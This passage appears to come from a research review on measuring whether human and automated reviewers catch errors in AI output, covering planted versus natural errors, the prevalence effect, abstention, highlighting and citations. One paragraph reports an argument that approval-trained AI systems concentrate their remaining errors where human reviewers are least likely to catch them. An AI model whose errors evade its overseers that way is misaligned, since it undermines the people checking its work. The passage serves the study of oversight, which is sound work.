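Precision can be high while the catch rate is low, because a checker that flags only the most blatant errors will nearly always be right. The researchers hand-checked only what the checker had flagged, so they could not tell how many mistakes it had missed in the real papers.

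The two rates give a rough estimate of how many mistakes the papers contain. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 per paper. If 83.2% of those are real, it found about 3.9 real mistakes per paper, and if it catches 60% of all mistakes, the average paper contains about 6.5. But the 60% was measured on planted mistakes, and if the checker catches only 30% of natural ones, the average is about 13.

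If a different mix of error types causes such a gap, researchers can correct for it. The checker found 66.7% of planted mistakes in mathematics and 53.8% of those in cross-references. Weighting each type's catch rate by how often the checker flagged that type in published papers gives an overall rate of about 62%, so the mix makes little difference here. This weighting can't correct for planted errors being more obvious than natural errors of the same type.

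### Why planted errors can be easier to find

A planted error often contradicts the text around it. In one example from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), the experimenters changed a paper's reported speed-up from 2.25-fold to 2.5-fold in one place but left the original figure in the results section. A reader can catch this by comparing the two passages, without knowing the subject. An author who had miscalculated the speed-up would probably have repeated the wrong number throughout. Lijo found a similar clue in an experiment with AI reviewers and financial briefs. When the planted error was another company's figure, the same number appeared twice in the brief, and reviewers caught 89% of these errors, compared with 44–67% of the other kinds.

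Mahmud's comparison of planted and natural errors is the cleanest, because it used the same 42 circuit designs for both. The planted bugs were small automatic changes, such as a swapped operator, and the natural ones were mistakes that AI models had made when writing the code. The 12 reviewing models missed 9 of 504 planted bugs (about 2%) and 28 of 504 natural ones (about 6%). Mahmud suggests that natural bugs are harder to spot because they sit in code that a model generated to look right, whereas a swapped operator stands out. An estimate based only on planted bugs would have understated the miss rate for natural bugs by a factor of about three.

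Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, found a much wider gap. They studied a system that answers questions from a database and withholds answers that score low on automatic checks. When they planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, the system withheld between 70% and 100% of each kind. It withheld only 43.7% of the underlying model's own wrong answers and 35.7% of its correct ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

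This is partly because the planted errors were the ones the checks had been designed to find. The experiment also shows why planted errors need a control. The system had already withheld a third or more of the answers before Venkat and Anjali planted errors in them, so some of the apparent catches had nothing to do with the planted errors.

The largest reported gap between planted and natural errors is hard to interpret. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, tested five AI models on code review using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of bugs found. The best model scored 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on bugs from real software projects. But the real code changes had a median length of 117 lines, against 5 for the planted ones, and software had inferred the location of each real bug from the lines programmers later changed. The longer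 changes and unreliable bug locations may explain much of the drop.

Even if planted errors overstate the catch rate, they might still show which reviewer is better, though the evidence is mixed. *DataTrace* (2026) tested AI systems on tracing faults in data. The models ranked in the same order on planted and natural faults, even though the two sets had entirely different types of faults. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, the model that came second on planted bugs came last on real ones, although all scores on real bugs were close to zero.

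All of these reviewers were automated, so the size of the gap could be different for human readers. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that training AI systems to win human approval concentrates their remaining errors among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Planted errors have not been selected in this way, which is a reason to expect a gap for human readers too. Like Ibrahim and colleagues' claim about more capable systems, this is an argument and not a measurement, but I find it plausible.

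A gap like this can badly mislead an organisation. Suppose the office's reviewers catch 60% of planted errors but only 40% of natural ones. The office examines its 85 rejected drafts and finds that 40 were wrong. If it divides 40 by the 60% rate for planted errors, it will estimate that there were 67 wrong drafts in total and that the reviewers missed 27. At the 40% rate for natural errors, there were actually 100 wrong drafts, and the reviewers missed 60.

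### When errors are rare

How often errors appear also affects the share of them that people catch. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. It is best known from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first such experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005. People missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of images, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

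In an experiment reported in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Majority votes of seven students missed even more, because most of the voters were usually wrong about a cancerous cell.

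Some of this may be explained by a shift in the criterion alone. Assume the office's reviewers keep the same sensitivity and still treat missing a wrong draft as 2.4 times as bad as flagging a correct one, as their criterion implied, but adjust the criterion perfectly to the error rate. They would catch 76% of wrong drafts if 30% of all drafts were wrong, 40% if 10% were wrong, and 7% if 2% were wrong. Real reviewers are unlikely to adjust so precisely, but the calculation shows that the catch rate can fall a lot without anyone becoming worse at recognising errors.

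People may also get worse at spotting errors when errors are rare. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* attributes much of this effect to drifting attention. Encountering an error may briefly restore attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing an AI agent, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the paper calls the evidence suggestive.

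An experiment in which 30% of the outputs are wrong may therefore overstate how vigilant people are towards a system that errs 2% of the time. Participants see an error in about every third output and have little time to relax, whereas a user of the real system sees one in 50. Most evidence for the prevalence effect comes from studies using images, so its size for written answers is uncertain. High error rates are still more practical for experiments, because at 2% each participant would have to read 1,500 outputs to see 30 wrong ones.

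### Planting errors in live work

Airport screening offers a way to measure the catch rate when real targets are very rare. Software inserts false images of guns, knives or bombs into some of the X-ray images of passengers' bags. After the screener has responded, the software reveals that the threat was false and records whether the screener spotted it. Supervisors can then calculate a catch rate from ordinary shifts, when screeners are under their usual time pressure.

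An office could do the same by adding wrong drafts to the review queue, as long as it stopped any that reviewers accepted from reaching an enquirer. Deciding how many to add is difficult. With one planted draft for every 100 real ones, the office would have only ten results after 1,000 real drafts. If reviewers caught four of the ten, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Adding more would give a better estimate, but would also make errors more common and could change how the reviewers behave.

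Epping and colleagues measured this change in a field experiment with 290 people on a commercial platform, where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and participants received feedback on those. The other two thirds were the real work, and 20% of them showed cancerous cells. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the known images from 20% to 50%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the real work but raised more false alarms.

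Planted errors can therefore improve reviewers' vigilance as well as measure it, which an organisation may welcome. But the measured catch rate applies only while the planting continues, and only to errors like the planted ones. Planting crude errors, for example, might train reviewers to look for crude errors.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

Two reviewers who check the same work separately can estimate how many errors both of them missed, without any planted errors. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals: biologists catch and mark some, then see how many of a second catch already have marks. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, analyses a version that the mathematician George Pólya suggested for proofreaders:

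Total errors ≈ (errors the first reader finds × errors the second reader finds) ÷ errors both find

If two reviewers work independently, the second should find the same share of the first reviewer's errors as of all errors. Suppose Ana and Ben each check all 1,000 of the office's drafts. Ana finds 40 wrong drafts and Ben finds 30, including 12 that Ana also found. Ben has found 30% of Ana's errors, so his 30 are probably about 30% of the total, which gives an estimate of 100 wrong drafts.

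Now suppose that 40 of the 100 wrong drafts are so fluent that neither reviewer can catch them. Ana and Ben find 40 and 30 as before, but all from the other 60, so they overlap more:

| | Independent reviewers | 40 errors that neither can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Ana finds | 40 | 40 |
| Ben finds | 30 | 30 |
| Both find | 12 | 20 |
| At least one finds | 58 | 50 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 60 |
| Estimated number unfound | 42 | 10 |
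| Actual number unfound | 42 | 50 |

The formula now gives 60, the number of errors that the reviewers could catch. The fluent errors don't affect any of the three counts, so the office would believe that 10 errors remained when there were 50. The review would also look more reliable because the two reviewers agree more often.

There is some evidence that reviewers share blind spots. *Errors in visual search* found that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, but miss more of the hard-to-see ones consistently. Running the same AI model twice does not replace a second reviewer. When Mahmud asked each of three models for five verdicts on each circuit, a model's five verdicts all agreed in 93–94% of cases, including many in which the verdict was wrong.

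Pairing a person with an AI system may cause the opposite problem. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers of scientific papers flagged largely different paragraphs. If two reviewers tend to catch different errors, few errors will appear on both lists and the estimate will be too high. If only 4 errors had appeared on both Ana's and Ben's lists, the formula would have given 300. Finding fluent errors that both reviewers miss requires checking the drafts against outside evidence, such as the records the answers should have come from.

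## Experiments with fluent wrong answers

Language models' wrong answers are usually as grammatical, well organised and confident as their right ones, so the quality of the writing gives readers little help in spotting errors. Recent experiments have measured how often people follow these wrong answers, whether they still admit to not knowing, and how sure they feel afterwards. It is much less clear that the smooth writing is what misleads them.

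### How often people follow the error

Some puzzles have a wrong answer that comes to mind almost at once. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven such puzzles in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* to study cognitive surrender, their term for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny.

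In their first experiment, 359 people solved the puzzles in a laboratory. A third worked alone, and the others had a chat window connected to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

When participants opened the chat, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. The second figure is a false acceptance rate, but it excludes puzzles where participants kept the chat closed. Participants opened the chat on only 52.8% of the puzzles for which it would have given a wrong answer, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of those puzzles.

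Even this figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people often make the same mistakes unaided. Participants without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when its answer was wrong, so access to a wrong answer lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. If the chatbot had no effect when the chat was closed, this whole drop came from the 52.8% of puzzles on which people opened it. The wrong answers then changed a net 27% or so of those cases from right to wrong (14.3 ÷ 52.8). In most of the other cases where participants accepted a wrong answer, they would probably have been wrong anyway.

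The data also don't fully support the label "cognitive surrender". Shaw and Nave recorded participants' answers but not how hard they thought about them, so even a participant who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing counts as having surrendered.

Across all the experiments, which had 1,372 participants, people who opened the chat and got a wrong answer followed it in 73.2% of cases. They rejected it and answered correctly in 19.7%, and rejected it but were still wrong in 7.1%. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its errors, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. A 30-second limit barely changed how often people followed wrong answers (72.3%, against 74.6% without a limit), although it made them worse at solving puzzles alone.

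The errors in these experiments were planted and unusually tempting. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, instead used an error that an AI tool made on its own. They asked 90 people on a crowd-work platform to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business, based on the ratio of cargo space to length. Some used an ordinary search engine and others used an AI tool built on GPT-3.5. On the first four pairs, the groups were about equally accurate, but the AI group took 1.6 minutes per task, against 3.4 for the search-engine group. The researchers chose the fifth pair because the tool tended to get it wrong. It gave one car's cargo space with the seats up instead of folded down. For this pair, 93% of the search-engine group chose correctly, compared with 47% of the AI group.

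The search records show that the tool's answer depended on how people phrased their queries. Of the 51 people in the AI group, 24 (47%) got correct information and chose the right car, so the 47% is not the share who noticed the error. The other 27 got wrong information, and all of them chose the wrong car. None of them asked the tool again about the doubtful figure. The false acceptance rate among people who were given the wrong information was therefore 100%, although with so few people the true rate could be as low as about 87%, and the experiment used only one difficult pair of cars.

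The experiment took place in spring 2023 with a model that is now old, and the tool gave no sources. A newer model would probably get this question right, but we still wouldn't know whether people would notice its remaining errors.

### Abstention as a third response

The measures so far cover only whether a person accepts or rejects an AI answer. People can also abstain, by saying they don't know or passing the question to someone else. Abstaining stops a wrong answer from going any further, though it doesn't produce a right one.

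*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on abstention with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always leave the answer blank or write "I don't know". Some participants could also get advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that answered these questions wrongly almost every time. The researchers chose such questions so that following the advice could not be a sensible use of a reliable tool. More capable models, including GPT-5.5, often answered the same questions correctly, apart from the hardest one.

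In the first experiment, participants without AI abstained on 36% of questions, while those who could ask it for advice abstained on 6%. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with answers recorded in advance, and the figures were 44% and 3%. In a later experiment, the advice appeared automatically beside each question, and participants abstained on 35% of questions without it and 1% with it. People therefore abstained less when advice was available, whether or not they had to ask for it.

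Three of the experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Participants in the paid groups gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for abstaining. The table shows results for 843 people in one of these experiments, where the paid groups saw a reminder of the payment rule with every question. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the other two columns.

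| | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| AI advice, no payment | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| No AI, payment | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI advice, payment | 16% | 8% | 76% |

Without payment, AI advice raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points. Of this rise, 30 points came from fewer abstentions and 17 from fewer right answers, so the advice led people to give wrong answers to some questions they could have answered correctly. Across all the unpaid groups in these three experiments, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%.

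Payment helped a little. Paid participants asked for advice on about 4.5 of the six questions, versus 5.3 for unpaid participants, and they abstained more and were right more often. But under the payment rule, answering earns money on average only if a person is more than 50% likely to be right. At the rates in the table, paid participants with AI advice would lose about 36 cents over six questions. Those without AI would lose about 3 cents, and anyone who abstained on every question would lose nothing.

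Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI advice would weaken the effect of payment on abstention, but none of the three experiments showed this clearly. Payment raised abstention by similar amounts with and without AI. Larger sums, or a threat to someone's reputation, might have had more effect.

The 87% in the table is not a false acceptance rate, because the researchers scored whether answers were right, not whether they matched the AI's, and some of the wrong answers were participants' own mistakes. The researchers also did not record whether participants looked for the answer elsewhere. The largest open question is what happens when the AI is usually right, because it would then often be reasonable for participants to stop answering "I don't know".

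Suppose the invented office lets its reviewers refer a draft to a specialist instead of accepting or rejecting it:

| | Wrong drafts | Correct drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 40 | 800 |
| Refer | 30 | 70 |
| Reject | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

The false acceptance rate is now 40%, down from 60%. If the office left the referred drafts out of the calculation, the rate would be 40 ÷ 70, or 57%, and the new option would seem to have had almost no effect. The office also needs a rule for how to count referred drafts in the catch rate, because reviewers identified 30 wrong drafts as wrong and held back another 30 without deciding whether they were wrong.

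A study that allows abstention should report it separately for wrong and correct outputs. In the office, reviewers referred 30% of wrong drafts but only about 8% of correct ones. If they had referred 10% of each, the specialist would have received just as many drafts, but only 10 of them would have been wrong.

### Payment, warnings and highlighting

Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback in an experiment on 450 people recruited online. For each right answer, about half of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery, and they learned immediately whether each answer was right. When these people opened the chat, their false acceptance rate was 57.7%, compared with 80.0% for the rest. Their false rejection rate was also lower, at 7.8% compared with 12.4%. Suspicion alone would have raised the false rejection rate, so payment and feedback did more than make people suspicious of the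 chatbot. Their sensitivity, d′, calculated with the signal detection formulas, was about 1.2, compared with 0.3 for the others.

However, payment and feedback did not clearly reduce the harm from wrong answers. With payment and feedback, people solved 64.2% of puzzles without the chatbot and 45.5% when a wrong chatbot answer was available, a gap of about 19 percentage points. Without payment and feedback, the gap was about 12 points, from 42.4% to 30.7%. People with payment and feedback did better on the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, but they also did better without the chatbot. The experiment also can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback, and few workplaces can tell people immediately whether they have made a mistake.

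Another approach is to mark the parts of an answer that are most likely to be wrong. In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues gave 120 people a similar car-comparison task with a tool based on GPT-3. They used this older model because it provided the probability it assigned to each part of its answer. One group saw plain text, another saw numbers with a probability of 50% or less highlighted in red, and a third also saw the more probable numbers highlighted in green. The same query produced the same words in all three groups.

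On the task that the researchers designed to produce an error, 26% of people chose the right car with plain text, 53% with red highlighting and 58% with red and green. The highlighting worked mainly by prompting people to check. Among people in the highlighting groups who began by asking for a full comparison of the two cars, 15 of 31 made a useful follow-up query on this task, compared with 5 of 24 on the previous task, where the answer was correct. People in the plain-text group hardly ever followed up on either task.

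This experiment made checking unusually rewarding. The researchers gave the model correct measurements for every query except the first one in the difficult task, so people who asked again could expect the right numbers. They also designed the task so that false numbers would usually be highlighted in red. In ordinary use, a model may repeat its error or assign a high probability to a false number. Highlighting that number in green could make people more likely to accept it.

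*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared highlighting with two other interventions. Its 400 participants each answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. The experiment used a two-stage design and gave participants advice from GPT-4o, which was wrong about half the time on the LSAT questions.

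The control group saw plain advice. A second group saw the same advice followed by a one-sentence reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with the less probable words highlighted. The fourth group saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so they had to work out the recommendation themselves. The table gives the LSAT results for cases where people's first answer differed from the AI's. The third column is the first divided by the second, and the last is calculated from the two rates with the formula for sensitivity.

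| | Followed helpful advice | Followed unhelpful advice | Appropriate reliance ratio | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 | 0.26 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 | 0.70 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 | 0.53 |

All three interventions made people follow unhelpful advice less often, although the reminder's effect was of borderline statistical significance. With highlighting, people also seem to have followed less of the helpful advice. Their sensitivity barely changed, which suggests that highlighting mostly made them more reluctant to follow any advice.

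The reminder looks like the best of the three interventions, but the evidence for it is weak. Bo and colleagues compared each intervention's appropriate reliance ratio with the control group's, once for the LSAT questions and three times for the jar estimates, which they scored in three ways. Of these twelve comparisons, only the one for the reminder on LSAT questions was statistically significant (p = 0.04), and one such result in twelve could easily be chance. Bo and colleagues also acknowledge that people who see the same reminder under every answer may learn to ignore it.

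The ratio can be misleading. Someone who followed 10% of helpful advice and 5% of unhelpful advice would score 2.0, higher than any group in the table, despite ignoring 90% of the helpful advice. The rates are also hard to compare with those from other studies, because Bo and colleagues count switching from one wrong LSAT answer to another as overreliance, and many measures exclude such switches.

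In the jar task, measured reliance also depends on how far people must move towards the AI's estimate before they count as relying on it. The control group followed unhelpful advice in 85% of cases if any movement counts, 61% if they had to move more than halfway, and 32% if they had to adopt the AI's number almost exactly. Reporting only one of these figures could make the same people look reckless or fairly careful.

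Participants could also earn a bonus for each of their two answers, first and second. This gave them a reason to choose different answers to improve their chances of winning at least one bonus, which may have made them seem more willing to follow advice than they were.

### Confidence after a wrong acceptance

A person who accepts a wrong answer with doubts may look at it again later, while someone who feels certain has little reason to. To measure this, researchers can ask how sure people are of each final answer, then compare the wrong answers they accepted with the correct ones:

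Confidence gap = average confidence in accepted correct answers − average confidence in accepted wrong answers

A large positive gap means people feel less sure when they have accepted an error, so an organisation could send their least confident decisions for a second check. A gap near zero means their confidence is little help in finding the errors. In a two-stage design, researchers can also measure how much confidence rises or falls after people see the AI's answer.

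Bo and colleagues took this second approach, using a scale from 1 to 5. On the LSAT questions, confidence rose more when people followed unhelpful advice or rejected helpful advice than when they made the right choice about the advice. Among people who followed the advice, only the group that saw the reminder gained significantly less confidence from unhelpful advice than from helpful advice. For the jars, no group showed a significant difference of this kind.

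Shaw and Nave found that people with the chatbot were more confident overall than people without it (77.0% against 65.3%), although about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident. In the experiment with payment and feedback, participants rated their confidence in each answer before learning whether it was right, and their average confidence hardly differed between puzzles with right and wrong chatbot answers. Still, a rating 10 points higher went with 22% greater odds of being right. These averages include puzzles on which people never opened the chat, so they only approximate confidence after accepting a wrong answer.

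The film questions produced a much larger effect. In an experiment with 812 people, Marcoccia and colleagues asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 after every question:

| | Average confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 29.6 | 28% |
| AI advice, no payment | 75.9 | 10% |
| No AI, payment | 37.7 | 33% |
| AI advice, payment | 73.5 | 17% |

Without AI, people's average confidence was close to the share of answers they got right. With AI advice, it was more than 55 points above that share, even when mistakes cost them money. This overconfidence may explain why payment did so little to restore abstention. The payment rule rewarded answering when the chance of being right was above 50%, so people who felt about 74% sure had good reason to answer. The comparison is rough, because a confidence rating of 74 may not mean that a person sees a 74% chance of being right.

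Asking about confidence may also change what people do. In this experiment, unpaid participants without AI abstained on 17% of questions, compared with 32% to 44% in the other experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that the confidence question had encouraged people to guess, and dropped it from later experiments. Researchers who want to measure both confidence and abstention could ask a random half of participants about their confidence and check whether the two halves abstain equally often.

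A general satisfaction survey is a poor substitute for measuring whether people accept wrong answers. In the first car-comparison experiment, people rated the AI tool and the search engine as about equally reliable, although more than half of the AI group had just received false information. They also rated the experience of using the AI tool much higher, at 4.41 out of 5 compared with 3.10 for the search engine.

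### Whether fluency is the cause

These experiments show that people often follow wrong answers in fluent text. To show that people follow them because the text is fluent, an experiment would need to compare smooth and clumsy versions of the same wrong answer. None of these comparisons does so:

| Comparison | What differed |
|---|---|
| Right and wrong chatbot answers to puzzles | Correctness |
| AI advice and no advice on film questions | Whether people saw an answer at all |
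| AI tool and search engine | Format, length, range of sources and sometimes correctness |
| Coloured and plain numbers | Visible signs of certainty |
| Advice with and without a reminder | One added sentence of caution |

The last two comparisons come closest to testing fluency, but both test expressed certainty instead, since the underlying prose was equally smooth in every version. The colour experiment kept the wording constant and changed only how certain the numbers looked, which shows that signs of doubt can reduce false acceptance. The reminder added one sentence to otherwise identical advice, and that sentence was the same whether the advice was right or wrong.

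Expressing doubt in the answer itself may also help. Spatharioti and colleagues cite earlier research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced overreliance, although the effect depended on the wording. Such phrases would be most useful if models used them mainly when they were wrong, because readers couldn't tell which answers to doubt if a model hedged them all equally.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as if they were people, argues that readers can mistake fluent language for factual accuracy. It notes that Shaw and Nave did not test whether humanlike cues cause cognitive surrender. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people in their own study may have stopped abstaining because they trusted the AI, because having any answer to hand made it seem easier to commit to one, or because fluent text suppressed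 the feeling of uncertainty that would normally make them pause.

If fluency causes false acceptance, developers could make people more careful by changing how a model writes. But that would achieve little if people would follow a bare "red" as readily as a polished paragraph about the team's red uniform. A useful first test would show some participants the bare answer and others the full paragraph, though the two versions would also differ in length and amount of explanation.

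A stricter test would use pairs of texts that have the same claims, reasons, length and stated confidence but differ in how easy they are to read. The clumsy version might have awkward word order and poor links between sentences. A separate group of readers would first check that the two versions differ in readability but not in meaning or apparent certainty. The experiment would also need correct answers, to measure false rejection. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the false acceptance rate from 60% to 50%, researchers would need about 390 independent judgments of wrong answers for each version. They would need more if each participant judged several answers.

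## Experiments with answers that cite sources

Chatbots and AI search tools now often attach links to their answers. Readers can open a link to compare the answer with evidence from outside the system, which may lead them to reject a wrong answer. But a link also makes an answer look better supported, even to readers who never open it, so they may accept a wrong answer just because it has a link.

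### Existence, support and opening

Whether a citation helps a reader catch an error depends on whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the reader opens it. Researchers check that the source exists by searching for it, but someone has to read it to check that it supports the claim. To find out whether readers opened it, researchers need a record of what those readers did.

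*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes references that don't exist from real ones that don't support the claim. Suppose a draft letter from the invented office gives the price of a parking permit as £60 and cites the council's real price list, where the price is £80. Checking that the list exists won't reveal the mistake, so someone has to read it. A link doesn't prove that a source exists. In a 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the paper summarises, Walters and Wilder found links in 18% of fabricated references and 5% of real ones.

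Readers may also be unable to find a cited source even when it is real and relevant. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of everyday conversations with chatbots, notes that an answer can refer to an official report without showing the evidence, and that a real source can be hard to identify or inspect.

A good result on one of these measures is therefore weak evidence of a good result on the others. Suppose a system gives 100 citations, all to real pages, but 30 of the pages don't support the claim. The system scores perfectly on existence, but a reader who opens five of the pages at random will find only one or two of the bad citations on average.

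### How sources affect reliance

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people rely less on wrong answers when they can open sources. In the experiment, 308 US adults each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. With each question they saw a response that the researchers had prepared in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. The researchers presented these responses as the output of a prototype AI system called "Theta".

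The experiment used a one-stage, 2 × 2 × 2 design. Theta's answer was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three clickable sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, on randomly assigned questions. Participants could open the sources, but the researchers asked them not to search the web.

The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The third column is the false acceptance rate, and the last is sensitivity, calculated from the two rates.

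| Theta's response | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Without sources, an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and agreement with wrong answers by about 5. With sources, the increases were about 7 points for right answers and about 9 for wrong ones.

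Sources reduced the false acceptance rate by 10 percentage points when answers had no explanation and by about 6 when they had one. People followed right answers slightly more often with sources, but Kim and colleagues don't list this increase among their statistically significant effects. There is stronger evidence that the effect of sources depended on whether the answer was right (p = 0.002). When answers had no explanation, sources multiplied the odds of people following a right answer by about 1.35 and the odds of them following a wrong one by about 0.6.

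The negative values of d′ mean that, without sources, people followed Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This is probably because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the participants in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer was often the more plausible one. Sources offset this disadvantage, but the resulting d′ of 0.15 is close to zero, so participants could still barely tell Theta's right answers from its wrong ones.

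Sources without an explanation produced the lowest false acceptance rate. If the rates in the table stayed the same for other systems, adding an explanation would still lead people to give more right answers overall whenever the system was right more than about 57% of the time. With a system that was right 90% of the time, people would give the right answer about 74% of the time with both sources and an explanation, and about 69% with sources alone. The rates might not stay the same, because Theta was wrong half the time and people may treat a more reliable system differently.

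Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. The one for the wrong answer about Brazil gave the country's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half, not two thirds. When the explanation for a wrong answer contained a contradiction, participants followed the answer in 69.7% of 155 cases, compared with 83.3% of 461 cases when the explanation was consistent. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, which appeared in the explanations for three of the twelve questions, so something else about those three questions could account for part of the difference.

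People followed fewer wrong answers when they had sources, but they were also more confident in their final answers when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave no explanation, their average confidence in these cases was 4.92 out of 7 without sources and 5.43 with them. Their rating of how well Theta had justified its wrong answer rose from 2.81 to 3.90, and the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 47%.

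### Trust in answers with irrelevant citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from GPT-4, were cut to at most three sentences, and had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to pages that a Google search had found for the answer, while others saw citations to pages chosen at random from those found for other people's questions.

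Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was not statistically significant, so a single citation seems to have produced nearly all of the increase.

Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when the citations were random, but their evidence is weak. Having citations added 0.39 points to an answer's rating, and 0.27 of that was lost when the citations were random, which leaves a gain of about 0.13 points over no citations. They did not test whether this gain differed from zero, and individual ratings varied so much that it could easily be chance. They also treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes all these results look more certain than they are.

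A larger experiment gives better evidence. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 people in the US answers from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above some search results. The answers covered nine topics, from gun control to vaccines. Some participants saw answers with reference links and others saw them without. The links were either valid or invalid (broken, incorrect or made up). People trusted answers with links more and were more willing to share them, and whether the links were valid made no detectable difference. In separate analyses of each topic, links clearly raised trust on only three of the nine: inflation, police oversight and whether AI will replace jobs.

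The experiments measured different things, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the finding that sources reduce reliance on wrong answers. Kim and colleagues counted how often people adopted an answer that the researchers knew was wrong. Li and Aral, and Ding and colleagues, asked people how much they trusted an answer. Nobody graded the answers in Ding and colleagues' experiment, so its data can't be used to calculate a false acceptance rate.

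Kim and colleagues found both effects in their experiment. Sources raised people's ratings of wrong answers, as in the trust studies, but made people less likely to adopt those answers. A reader can be impressed that an answer has sources, then open one and find that the answer is wrong.

The quality of the sources also differed. Kim and colleagues used real, relevant pages that mostly contained accurate information, so a participant who opened one had a good chance of finding the error. A random or broken link does not help anyone find the error but may still make a wrong answer look more credible, and Kim and colleagues warn that poor sources could increase reliance for this reason.

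*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes doctors using a dermatology model that cited sources for its advice. The doctors relied on the advice more when the citations appeared to support it more strongly, even when the advice was wrong. The model was rarely wrong, so the estimates for wrong advice are imprecise. They also may not show cause and effect, because the study used ratings of the citations' support instead of varying it at random. The paper proposes a better experiment, which would pair right and wrong advice with sources that support it, contradict it or are merely on the same topic, or with no sources at all.

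Ding and colleagues also found that people gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. Participants chose what to check, so the lower ratings may reflect doubts they already had rather than an effect of checking. Ding and colleagues favour the explanation that doubt led people to check, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them. They also found that after people checked a citation, even a random one, their ratings of later answers did not fall.

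In Li and Aral's experiment, people who trusted the AI answers more clicked links more often but spent less time on each task, so opening a link isn't always a sign of doubt. To find out how checking sources affects trust or reliance, researchers would have to assign it, for example by requiring a random half of participants to open a source before answering.

### The checking rate

The checking rate is the share of outputs for which a person consults any independent evidence:

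Checking rate = outputs for which the person consults independent evidence ÷ all outputs

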